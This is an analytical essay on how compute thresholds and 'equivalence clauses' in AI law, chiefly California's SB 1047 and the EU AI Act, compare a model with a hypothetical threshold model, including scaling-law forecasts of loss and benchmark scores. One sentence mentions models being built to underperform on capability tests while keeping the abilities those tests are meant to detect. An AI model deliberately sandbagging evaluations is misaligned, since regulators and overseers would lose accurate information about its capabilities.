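# Comparing AI models with a hypothetical model trained at a compute threshold

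## What an equivalence clause asks a developer to compare

Several laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. An equivalence clause extends a law's duties to any model that performs about as well as a model trained at that threshold would. The main example appeared in early drafts of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, until an amendment removed it in June 2024. To apply such a clause, a developer has to compare its own model's score with the score of the threshold model. But nobody may ever have trained the threshold model, and it is unclear whether anyone can know what it would score.

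### Training compute and benchmarks

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. Training software feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach that total, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed.

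For most large language models a simple approximation gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission (2025) recommends the formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model at 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,300 times as much compute, which corresponds to, for example, one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

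Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. The Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%, a tolerance meant partly for estimates made before training has finished.

Under the formula, models of different sizes can have the same value of C. The Commission's worked examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion. Their training compute is nearly the same, 1.3 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, though the second model is more than four times the size of the first.

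Performance needs a separate measure, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge scored by the share of questions a model answers correctly. The score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, time limits and software used to run the test. Heim and Koessler point out that slight changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers.

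### Why laws count compute first

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU threshold as in force and the US order as revoked.

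Training compute is an appealing measure largely because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and usually has to anyway, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices.

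A compute threshold makes sense only if compute affects what models can do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, quotes a statement on this by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. He wrote that models' average performance is predictably related to the compute used to train them, while performance on any individual task tends to rise with compute but less predictably. The dangers the bill was concerned with, such as help with building a biological weapon, depend on particular abilities, so average performance is a less direct guide to harm even though it is easier to predict.

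Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, the error with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore argue that the weight of a duty should match the quality of the measurement that triggers it. A cheap, crude measure should trigger duties that cost little or that the developer can later drop, such as notifying a regulator, evaluating the model and taking temporary precautions. A measure closer to risk can justify expensive and lasting safeguards. In practice, compute serves as an initial filter, and developers then evaluate the capabilities of models above the threshold to decide which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological assessments begin with the concentration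 of a contaminant and proceed to a full study of risk only if it exceeds a set level.

Heim and Koessler's reasons for keeping capability evaluations out of the first stage are also relevant to equivalence clauses. Nobody can evaluate a model before it exists, thorough evaluation takes a great deal of effort, and a developer could design a model to do badly on the chosen tests while keeping the abilities they are meant to detect. Forecasting a model's capabilities would avoid the first problem, but Heim and Koessler judge such forecasts "likely still highly unreliable", citing strong disagreement among forecasters. That disagreement is a reason for caution, though it does not show how large the errors are.

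The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes compute in *Measuring Training Compute* as a useful proxy until better measures mature, and as one possible trigger for evaluating capabilities directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower use for thresholds, which is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. It advises against using them to track a specific level of capability over the years, because training methods keep getting more efficient.

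### Capable models below the line

A compute-based filter misses any model that reaches high capability with less compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, collects cases in which small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, with 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to capability. They are weaker evidence about compute, because 6ND also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model may have been trained on far more text.

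Developers can reduce the compute that counts toward a threshold in several ways. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* observes that current policies typically don't count the compute used to train the larger model. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in a model that works this way. These figures are illustrative, but Erben and colleagues similarly say that the correlation between capability and compute used in the main training phase has weakened.

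The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that training was becoming more efficient and that critics worried the 10^26 FLOP threshold would soon be insufficient. SB 1047 therefore also covered a model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained above 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Because the comparison is fixed to 2024, the clause covers models trained with less compute as methods improve, without any amendment.

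The usual alternative is to let officials change the threshold, as both the American order and the EU Act do. But Heim and Koessler show that it is disputed whether the threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a given capability then takes less compute. It is also a reason to raise it, since more developers, including smaller ones, will cross the threshold and regulators will learn that some of the models above it are harmless. An equivalence clause settles this in advance by holding a level of performance constant, which is the use of thresholds that Erben and colleagues advise against.

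Heim and Koessler hold that any measure used as an initial filter should be easy to take early in a model's life, and they exclude capability evaluations from that role for this reason. An equivalence clause instead makes performance part of the filter, so a developer has to judge a model's performance just to learn whether the law applies. A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The committee's staff, who were otherwise sympathetic to the bill, agreed that the definition lacked clarity.

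### The comparison written as a formula

The comparison is easier to examine in symbols. An equivalence clause covers a model m if

S(m) ≥ S*(C, y) − δ

S(m) is the score of the developer's model on the chosen benchmarks. S*(C, y) is the expected score of the threshold model, a hypothetical model trained with just over the threshold compute C using the methods of the reference year y. In SB 1047, C was 10^26 FLOP and y was 2024. The margin δ is how far below S*(C, y) the developer's model may score and still count as "similar". A statute can specify C and y in a few words, but four other things remain unknown.

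One question is which benchmarks go into S. The bill referred to benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance, and the committee asked who would decide which ones these were. The choice can determine whether a model counts as equivalent. Heim and Koessler name three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone (MATH, MGSM and GSM8K), and a model could match the threshold model on one of them but fall short on another.

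If nobody has trained a model of that kind, the developer has to forecast S*. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller models and extrapolated to larger ones.

Even a perfect forecast of S* would give only an average. Two teams with the same compute in the same year would choose different data, model sizes and finishing steps, so their models would score differently. Suppose the average is 70 points and individual models range from 64 to 76. A new model with 66 points would score higher than some threshold models but lower than most. Whether a law should cover it depends on whether "a model trained at the threshold" means a typical model or just a possible one.

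The last unknown is the margin, δ. A margin of zero would reduce "similar or greater" to "equal or greater", so the word "similar" presumably requires some margin, but it does not specify how many points. The margin also has to be reasonable given the forecast's error, because a two-point margin around a score that might be off by six would look more precise than it is.

The left side of the inequality, S(m), is also uncertain before training. SB 1047 placed duties on developers at that stage, when they could only predict S(m). A developer can measure S(m) once the model exists, but S* remains a prediction until someone builds the threshold model.

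If expected scores rise steadily with compute, a developer can equivalently ask how much compute the methods of the reference year would have needed to reach S(m). This amount is the model's effective compute. If the margin is zero, the clause covers the model when its effective compute is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as promising for research but recommend against using it in regulation for now, because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use or at what point in a model's life to apply it. A developer who uses effective compute also still has to forecast how scores rise with compute under the methods of the reference year.

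### Hypothetical models, existing models and fixed scores

A law could compare a model's performance with a published score or an existing model instead of a hypothetical one. The EU's AI Act refers to existing models when it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A developer has a finished model that scores 69 on an agreed benchmark.

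Suppose the law covers every model that scores 70 or more under stated test conditions. The developer's model scores 69, so the law does not cover it. Suppose instead that the law covers models within three points of a particular released model. The developer tests both models with the same setup, and the released model scores 71. The cut-off is therefore 68, and the law covers the developer's model. In either case, people can dispute the prompts, the tools or the effect of chance variation between runs, but they can settle much of this by testing again.

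Suppose the law covers models that score within three points of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by the methods of 2024. When Wiener explained his bill, he said the largest models trained so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP, and the bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models above its threshold would be substantially more powerful than any in existence. So the developer has to extrapolate. Say its model scores 69, and typical models from 2024 scored 50 at 10^24 FLOP and 62 at 10^25. If the next tenfold increase in compute also adds 12 points, the threshold model would score 74 and the cut-off would be 71, so the law would not cover the developer's model. If the increase adds only 6 points, the threshold model would score 68 and the cut-off would be 65, so the law would apply. The developer cannot find out which extrapolation is right by testing its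 own model further.

Training the hypothetical model would produce only one score, from one team's choice of data and model size, whereas S* is the average score over all the models that competent teams might have trained. The chips would also cost around $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, before salaries and trial runs, and the team would have to use 2024 methods even if better ones had since appeared.

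## How legislators have worded the comparison

California's legislators reworded SB 1047's comparison in the spring of 2024 and deleted it in June. Developers would have compared their models with different things under different versions, so what S* refers to depends on the version.

| Version | Compute test | Comparison with another model |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar performance on commonly used benchmarks, or a lower result on one benchmark but similar general capability |
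| April 16, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, in any year | Enough compute to expect performance similar to or greater than that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 |
| June 5, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | None |
| September 3, 2024 (final) | The same until 2027, then a compute figure set by a state agency, still with the $100 million condition | None |

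### From February to April

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). His first version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models. Industry best practices and standard-setting organizations were to guide that judgement. The bill also covered a model that fell short on one specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". Without that provision, a developer could have avoided the law with a model that was poor at mathematics, for example, but matched its rivals at everything else.

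The February text did not say what the performance had to be similar to. The obvious candidate is a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which the same sentence had just mentioned. But the law firm DLA Piper, in *California's SB-1047* (2024), told its clients that the bill covered a model with "similar performance to that of a state-of-the-art foundation model", which is a comparison with models that already existed. On that reading, the bill would have covered the leading models of early 2024 immediately, even though, as the firm observed, no model of the current generation had used computing power on the scale of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

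The two readings would also have diverged over time, because the state of the art rises while a threshold model tied to 2024 stays the same. If the comparison were with the state of the art, a model equal to the best systems of 2024 might no longer have counted two years later.

The compute test also contained the words "in 2024", which, taken literally, excluded a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to its April 2 analysis that the words were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them from that paragraph. In the bill's April 16 text, the year appears only in the comparison.

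The year in SB 1047's clause keeps the threshold model fixed while training methods improve, and the essay *thoughts on sb 1047* says this is the year's purpose. Without the year, the threshold model would always have the latest methods, and the clause would cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP only if they were unusually strong.

The April text, unlike February's, also named the threshold model explicitly. It covered "similar or greater" performance, not just "similar". Read strictly, the February wording would have exempted a model that used less compute than the threshold but performed far better than the threshold model, which surely nobody intended. Legislators also dropped the separate provision about a single weak benchmark and the reference to standard-setting organizations. They added the words "sufficiently large", which tied the expectation of similar performance to the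 amount of compute.

### The wording of April 16

In the California Legislature's April text, the comparison covered a model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained at the compute threshold. The developer had to assess performance with benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models".

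"Reasonably" makes this an objective standard. A developer could not avoid coverage by sincerely believing that its model would perform badly if an informed person would have expected otherwise. But the clause did not specify whose information counts. A developer that has trained dozens of small trial models can predict the result of a large run much better than an outsider who knows only how much compute it will use. If those trials show that a planned model will probably do worse than others of its size, the developer could reasonably expect a low score while an outsider could reasonably expect an ordinary one.

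The word "could" may matter even more. If a model *would* reasonably be expected to match the threshold model, most sound forecasts predict a match, whereas "could" may require only one such forecast. In the invented example where a developer's model scored 69, the threshold model would have scored either 74 or 68, depending on how one extrapolated from smaller models. If both extrapolations are defensible, the developer could reasonably expect its model to be similar or not to be. On a literal reading of "could", the forecast of 68 is enough for the law to apply. Wide disagreement among forecasters would then bring more models under the law. The drafters did not write "more likely than not", though a court might well have found the literal reading too harsh and required the more probable forecast.

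Developers broadly share a set of benchmarks, but "commonly used" doesn't specify which ones count or as of what date. Because "in 2024" comes immediately before the reference to benchmarks, it could be read as limiting them to those in common use that year. It more naturally refers to when the threshold model was trained. On that reading, the benchmarks would be whichever ones were common when the developer made its assessment, and someone would have to estimate how a 2024 model would have done on tests that may not have existed in 2024. The AI Alliance, a group that campaigns for open AI development, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill relied on "undefined benchmarks".

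The words "general performance" narrow the choice somewhat. They suggest an overall judgement across several tests, so a model would not qualify just by matching the threshold model on one of them. The bill's limited duty exemption supports this reading. To obtain the exemption by comparison with another model, a developer had to expect lower performance "on all benchmarks" relevant to the definition. The drafters required a result on every test there, but not in the equivalence clause.

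Legislators also did not specify in the equivalence clause what condition a model should be in when a developer tests its general performance. S(m) could therefore be the model's score straight after its main training run, or its score after the developer has improved it and connected it to other software. The same ambiguity applies to the threshold model, and a fair comparison would have to treat both models alike. By contrast, the legislators' definition of hazardous capabilities includes abilities that appear only after outside experts have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or modified it in other ways, such as by giving it tools.

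### Whether the plan or the finished model decides

"Sufficiently large" describes the quantity of computing power. On a strict reading, then, the clause depends on whether a training run of that size could be expected to produce a model as good as the threshold model, regardless of the score the developer's model eventually gets.

This amounts to a second compute threshold, one that falls over time. Let T(C, t) be the score that a typical developer would get from training compute C with the methods available at time t. The second threshold, E(t), is the smallest C for which

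T(C, t) ≥ S*(10^26, 2024) − δ

As methods improve, T rises for any given C and E(t) falls, while the right-hand side stays the same. E(t) is the amount of planned compute above which a developer's model is covered.

The alternative is to look at the finished model's benchmark results. Two invented cases show how the choice of reading can change whether a model is covered. In the first, a developer plans a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a time when runs of that size usually match the threshold model, but the run goes badly and the model scores far lower. The strict reading still covers the model, because the compute was large enough to expect a match, but a test based on results does not. In the second, a developer uses only 10^25 FLOP, which would not normally be enough, but has exceptionally good training data and produces a model that matches the threshold model. A test based on results covers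 this model, and the strict reading does not.

An equivalence clause exists to catch cases like the second, so the bill's purpose supports looking at results, but the drafting history supports the strict reading. In the February text, the expectation applied to the model itself, "a model that could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly. The drafters later changed this so that the expectation followed from the compute, and a court would ordinarily assume that they intended to change the clause's meaning.

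Timing is another problem with a test based on results. Under the April text, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before it started training, unless it had the limited duty exemption. The developer could not have known whether these duties applied if coverage depended on scores that would exist only months later.

A reading between the two is possible. The developer would forecast its model's score from the whole plan, including data and methods as well as compute, and compare the forecast with S*. The finished model's score would be evidence of whether the forecast had been reasonable. This reading fits the timing of the duties and would cover a developer with exceptional data, provided that the developer knew in advance how good the data were. It requires a slightly loose interpretation of "sufficiently large", since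 the compute would be sufficient only in combination with the rest of the plan, but it is probably the most consistent with the bill as a whole.

A model may score higher than its developer reasonably forecast. Once the developer measures the high score, it can plainly expect high performance, but it is too late to meet the duties that apply before training. The bill allowed a developer that had made a good-faith mistake about the limited duty exemption to report it within 30 days of completing training. The definition of a covered model had no similar allowance for mistakes about coverage.

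The clause would also have affected companies that rent out computing power, because the bill required operators of large clusters to assess any customer using enough of it to train a covered model. The bill applied to clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations, and its operator can tell from its own records whether a customer has used that much. But if some developers can match the threshold model with a quarter of the compute, under three days on the same cluster is enough to train a covered model. To know whether that is the case, the operator would need to estimate E(t) and, on the middle reading, know the customer's data and methods, which customers have good reason to keep secret.

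### Which model counts as the threshold model

The April text compared a developer's model with "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The phrase could refer to a real or hypothetical model, and to a good or bad one.

The threshold model is better understood as hypothetical than as a real model that somebody trained in 2024. Real models would make the comparison much easier, since anyone with access could test them, but there may have been none. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who study compute thresholds, knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP when they wrote around the turn of 2025, though a developer may have trained one without announcing its compute. Legislators drafting in April 2024 could not have known whether anyone would train such a model by December. If nobody did, a clause that referred only to real models would have had no effect,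 and courts generally avoid interpreting a provision in a way that makes it useless.

Summaries written at the time of the bill described the comparison differently. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrased it as capabilities similar to "what 10^26 flops would have gotten you in 2024", which refers to what that amount of compute could achieve, whether or not anyone had used it. *thoughts on sb 1047* refers to the performance of "models in 2024", which is closer to a comparison with actual models. Both are informal summaries by people mainly interested in other parts of the bill, and the writers may not have noticed the difference.

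A hypothetical threshold model might still be the weakest, the typical or the best model that 10^26 FLOP could have produced in 2024.

The argument for comparing against the weakest model trained with that much compute rests on the word "an". If a developer's model matches even one such model, it is as good as "an" artificial intelligence model of that kind. A lawyer reading the bill literally could point to a badly run project that had used 10^26 FLOP on poor data to produce a mediocre model, and claim that the bill covers every model of the same quality. This reading sets no minimum quality, because a developer can waste any amount of compute. The law would then cover huge numbers of ordinary models, although the bill evidently aims to regulate the most powerful ones.

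There is a stronger case for reading the clause as referring to the best achievable model. Companies willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run employ skilled people and try hard to get the most out of it, so what one could expect from 10^26 FLOP in 2024 is arguably what a leading laboratory would have produced. The text gives this reading limited support, since it mentions "state-of-the-art foundation models" only to identify the benchmarks. The clause also refers to a model trained with *greater than* 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 10^27 fits the description too and would presumably be better. There is therefore no best model that fits unless one assumes compute just over the threshold.

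Comparing against a typical model avoids both extremes. "Reasonably be expected" refers to ordinary outcomes. The phrase grammatically describes the developer's own model, but it would be odd to compare an ordinary expectation for that model with an extreme case of the hypothetical one. The definition of S* as an expected score follows this reading. It requires deciding whose results are typical, because an average over the few laboratories able to carry out such a run in 2024 would be higher than an average over everyone who might have rented enough chips.

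The clause also did not specify a month. A developer starting work in December 2024 had more published methods to draw on than one starting in January, so the threshold model would be better at the end of the year than at the beginning. Nor did the clause specify whether a model is trained "in 2024" when its training begins or when it ends. A run of this size can take several months, so one that began in November 2024 and finished the following March could belong to either year.

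Legislators could have removed much of this uncertainty by adding one sentence. For example, it could have set the comparison as the performance a competent developer could reasonably have expected from just over 10^26 operations, using methods known on December 31, 2024. That would rule out the weakest model, exclude runs of 10^27 operations and settle the date. The developer would still have to estimate the score, but everyone would be estimating the same quantity.

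### The June amendment

The clause was still in the bill when the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly deleted the clause in its first amended version, dated June 5. Until then, the wording had not changed since the April 16 version.

Legislators replaced the equivalence clause with a condition about cost. A covered model now had to have used more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power also had to be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The equivalence clause could extend the law to models that failed the compute test, while the cost condition can exclude models that pass it.

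At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a $100 million run would have used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would have passed the compute test but still been exempt. If renting chips cost 50% more, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $105 million, and the cost condition would make no difference. The price of compute tends to fall in the long run, however. If it fell to half of Heim and Koessler's figure, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would apply only above that. The new definition would therefore have covered only larger and larger runs as chips became cheaper, while the equivalence clause would have extended to smaller runs as methods improved.

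In exchange, developers got a figure they could calculate, since cloud prices are published and a developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. The June text required the developer to reasonably assess the cost "at the time of training", which is vague for a run lasting months. The final version, in the California Legislature's text of September 3, instead used prices "at the start of training", a precise date that the equivalence clause never had.

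In an analysis for a hearing on June 18, a California Assembly committee praised the certainty of the new rule. Responding to what it called misconceptions about the bill, the committee stressed that the $100 million figure "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the deletion severely weakened it. He called the change "The Big Flip" and blamed industry lobbying and false claims about the bill for pushing Wiener into it, but a wish for a simpler definition would also explain the change.

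The equivalence clause was supposed to keep the definition up to date automatically. The committee proposed that a new state body also update it, by revising the compute threshold every year from 2027 to reflect technological developments. The final bill gave this task to the Government Operations Agency, and the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force if the agency failed to act.

But they could not have reproduced its effect. The agency could change only the compute figure, while the statute fixed the $100 million condition and adjusted it only for inflation. Suppose that by 2028 developers could match the threshold model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that figure, but a run of that size costs about $14 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the model would still have been exempt. The final bill also covered fine-tuning runs of at least 3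 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million, but only if the developer started from a model that was already covered. An efficient model trained from scratch would have remained outside the law no matter how capable it was.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither approach took effect. California's next attempt, SB 53, also relied on compute. A statement in the Legislature's analysis describes the bill as applying only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

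### The European comparison with existing models

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also combines a compute threshold with a comparison of capabilities, but it compares models with existing ones.

The EU AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that crosses the Act's compute threshold is only presumed to have these capabilities. SB 1047's April text instead treated any model that crossed its compute threshold as a covered model, whatever its capabilities.

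Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is the European provision most similar to the equivalence clause. It allows the European Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the model's level of autonomy. Some criteria are unrelated to performance, such as the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

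Under SB 1047, a developer of a model below the compute threshold had to apply the equivalence clause to itself before training. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission makes the comparison and announces the result, so the provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for the model) knows from the date of the decision that it has been designated. However, a capable model may be on the market for some time before the Commission examines it.

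A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject arguments that lack sufficient support. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

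Large training runs are planned in advance, so a provider may well know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. Any argument it makes at that point about the model's capabilities has to rely on a forecast. But the most advanced models are already available for testing, or at least have published results. In the inequality S(m) ≥ S* − δ, the provider is uncertain about the left side for a few months but can look up much of the right side. Under SB 1047's April text, a developer had to forecast both sides.

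The European definition compares a model with existing ones, but it does not specify how many count as "the most advanced", and the best model in one field may be second-rate in another. More fundamentally, the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model, so a model that once met it may fall behind without becoming any less dangerous. The reference year in SB 1047 would have prevented this, but no regulator could have tested the hypothetical model that the bill used for comparison.

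## Predicting the benchmark scores of a model nobody has trained

A developer can forecast a hypothetical model's benchmark scores by training small models with the same methods and extrapolating from them. The developer usually uses a scaling law to predict the hypothetical model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and then uses a fitted curve to convert that loss into a benchmark score.

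### From compute to loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is not in the training data. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 1.88, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15.3%, and at 1.80, about 16.5%.

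Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The five constants (E, A, B, a and b) have to come from experiments.

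A compute threshold fixes only the product of N and D, so the forecaster also has to assume how the developer divides compute between size and data. The usual assumption is the division with the lowest loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point, making the model 1% larger would help as much as adding 1% more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if a and b are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes as compute grows.

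The division of compute between parameters and data affects benchmark scores. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU. A forecast based on the best division therefore assumes that whoever trains the threshold model divides compute well.

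### The loss at 10^26 FLOP

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants again. They recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of the dots on a published graph, and then fitted the same formula. Here are both sets of constants, applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
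|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Best model size | 424 billion parameters | 1.02 trillion parameters |
| Best amount of data | 39.3 trillion tokens | 16.4 trillion tokens |
| Loss from limited size | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Predicted loss | 1.795 | 1.880 |

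The replication's figure of 1.88 is more credible. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the models' errors instead of adding them, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The new constants fit the recovered data significantly better. They also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The original constants imply about 70.

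At 10^21 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments, the two formulas give almost the same loss (2.30 and 2.31). They diverge at 10^26 FLOP because it is so far outside that range. The largest fixed compute budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/33,000 of the threshold.

The gap of 0.085 corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the original constants, a developer would reach a loss of 1.88 using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. No amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.795 with the replication's constants, because the floor E is 1.817. The standard error on that floor is 0.03, so the replication's forecast, though better, could easily be off by a few hundredths.

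*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) points out that the formula was meant for choosing between model size and data, not for predicting the loss itself. In one test, the researchers fitted the formula only to the low-compute runs in Hoffmann's data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had fitted the complete data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had some reason to favor this result, but it is what one would expect from the calculation above.

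The figures 1.80 and 1.88 both describe the training methods of 2022, and researchers can't directly compare losses measured on different texts, so neither figure is a forecast for SB 1047's threshold model. A developer would have to estimate the constants again using data and methods from 2024.

### From loss to a benchmark score

Scores on many benchmarks stay near the level of guessing while the loss is high, climb steeply over some range and then level off. A common formula for this S-shaped curve is

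S = g + (h − g)/(1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

where g is the score from guessing, h is the highest attainable score, L0 is the loss at which a model is halfway between them, and k is the steepness of the climb.

The effect of a 0.085 gap in the loss depends on where it falls on the curve. Take an invented benchmark with g = 0, h = 100 and k = 10. If L0 is 1.90, a loss of 1.795 gives a score of 74 and a loss of 1.880 gives 55. With a margin of three points, a model that scores 65 would fall outside the equivalence clause under the first forecast and within it under the second. If the benchmark is easier and L0 is 2.20, the scores are 98 and 96, so the disagreement about the loss hardly matters. But a benchmark on which every strong model scores about 97 is not much use for deciding which models are equivalent.

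The curve can also be wrong. If all the small models score no better than guessing, their results give almost no information about where scores start to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints of varying strength, so that even small ones solve some problems. It fits a single formula relating scores to compute and hint level, then uses it to predict the scores of larger models without hints.

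### Forecasts checked against trained models

The best-known early test is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. OpenAI described the prediction as highly accurate and plotted it, but did not give a figure for the error.

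OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows a very close prediction for one group. OpenAI says that its predictions for four of the others were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The company registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them more convincing. But it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on selected problems, and an equivalence clause would need the score on the whole benchmark.

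The same report shows that extrapolation can predict a change in the wrong direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

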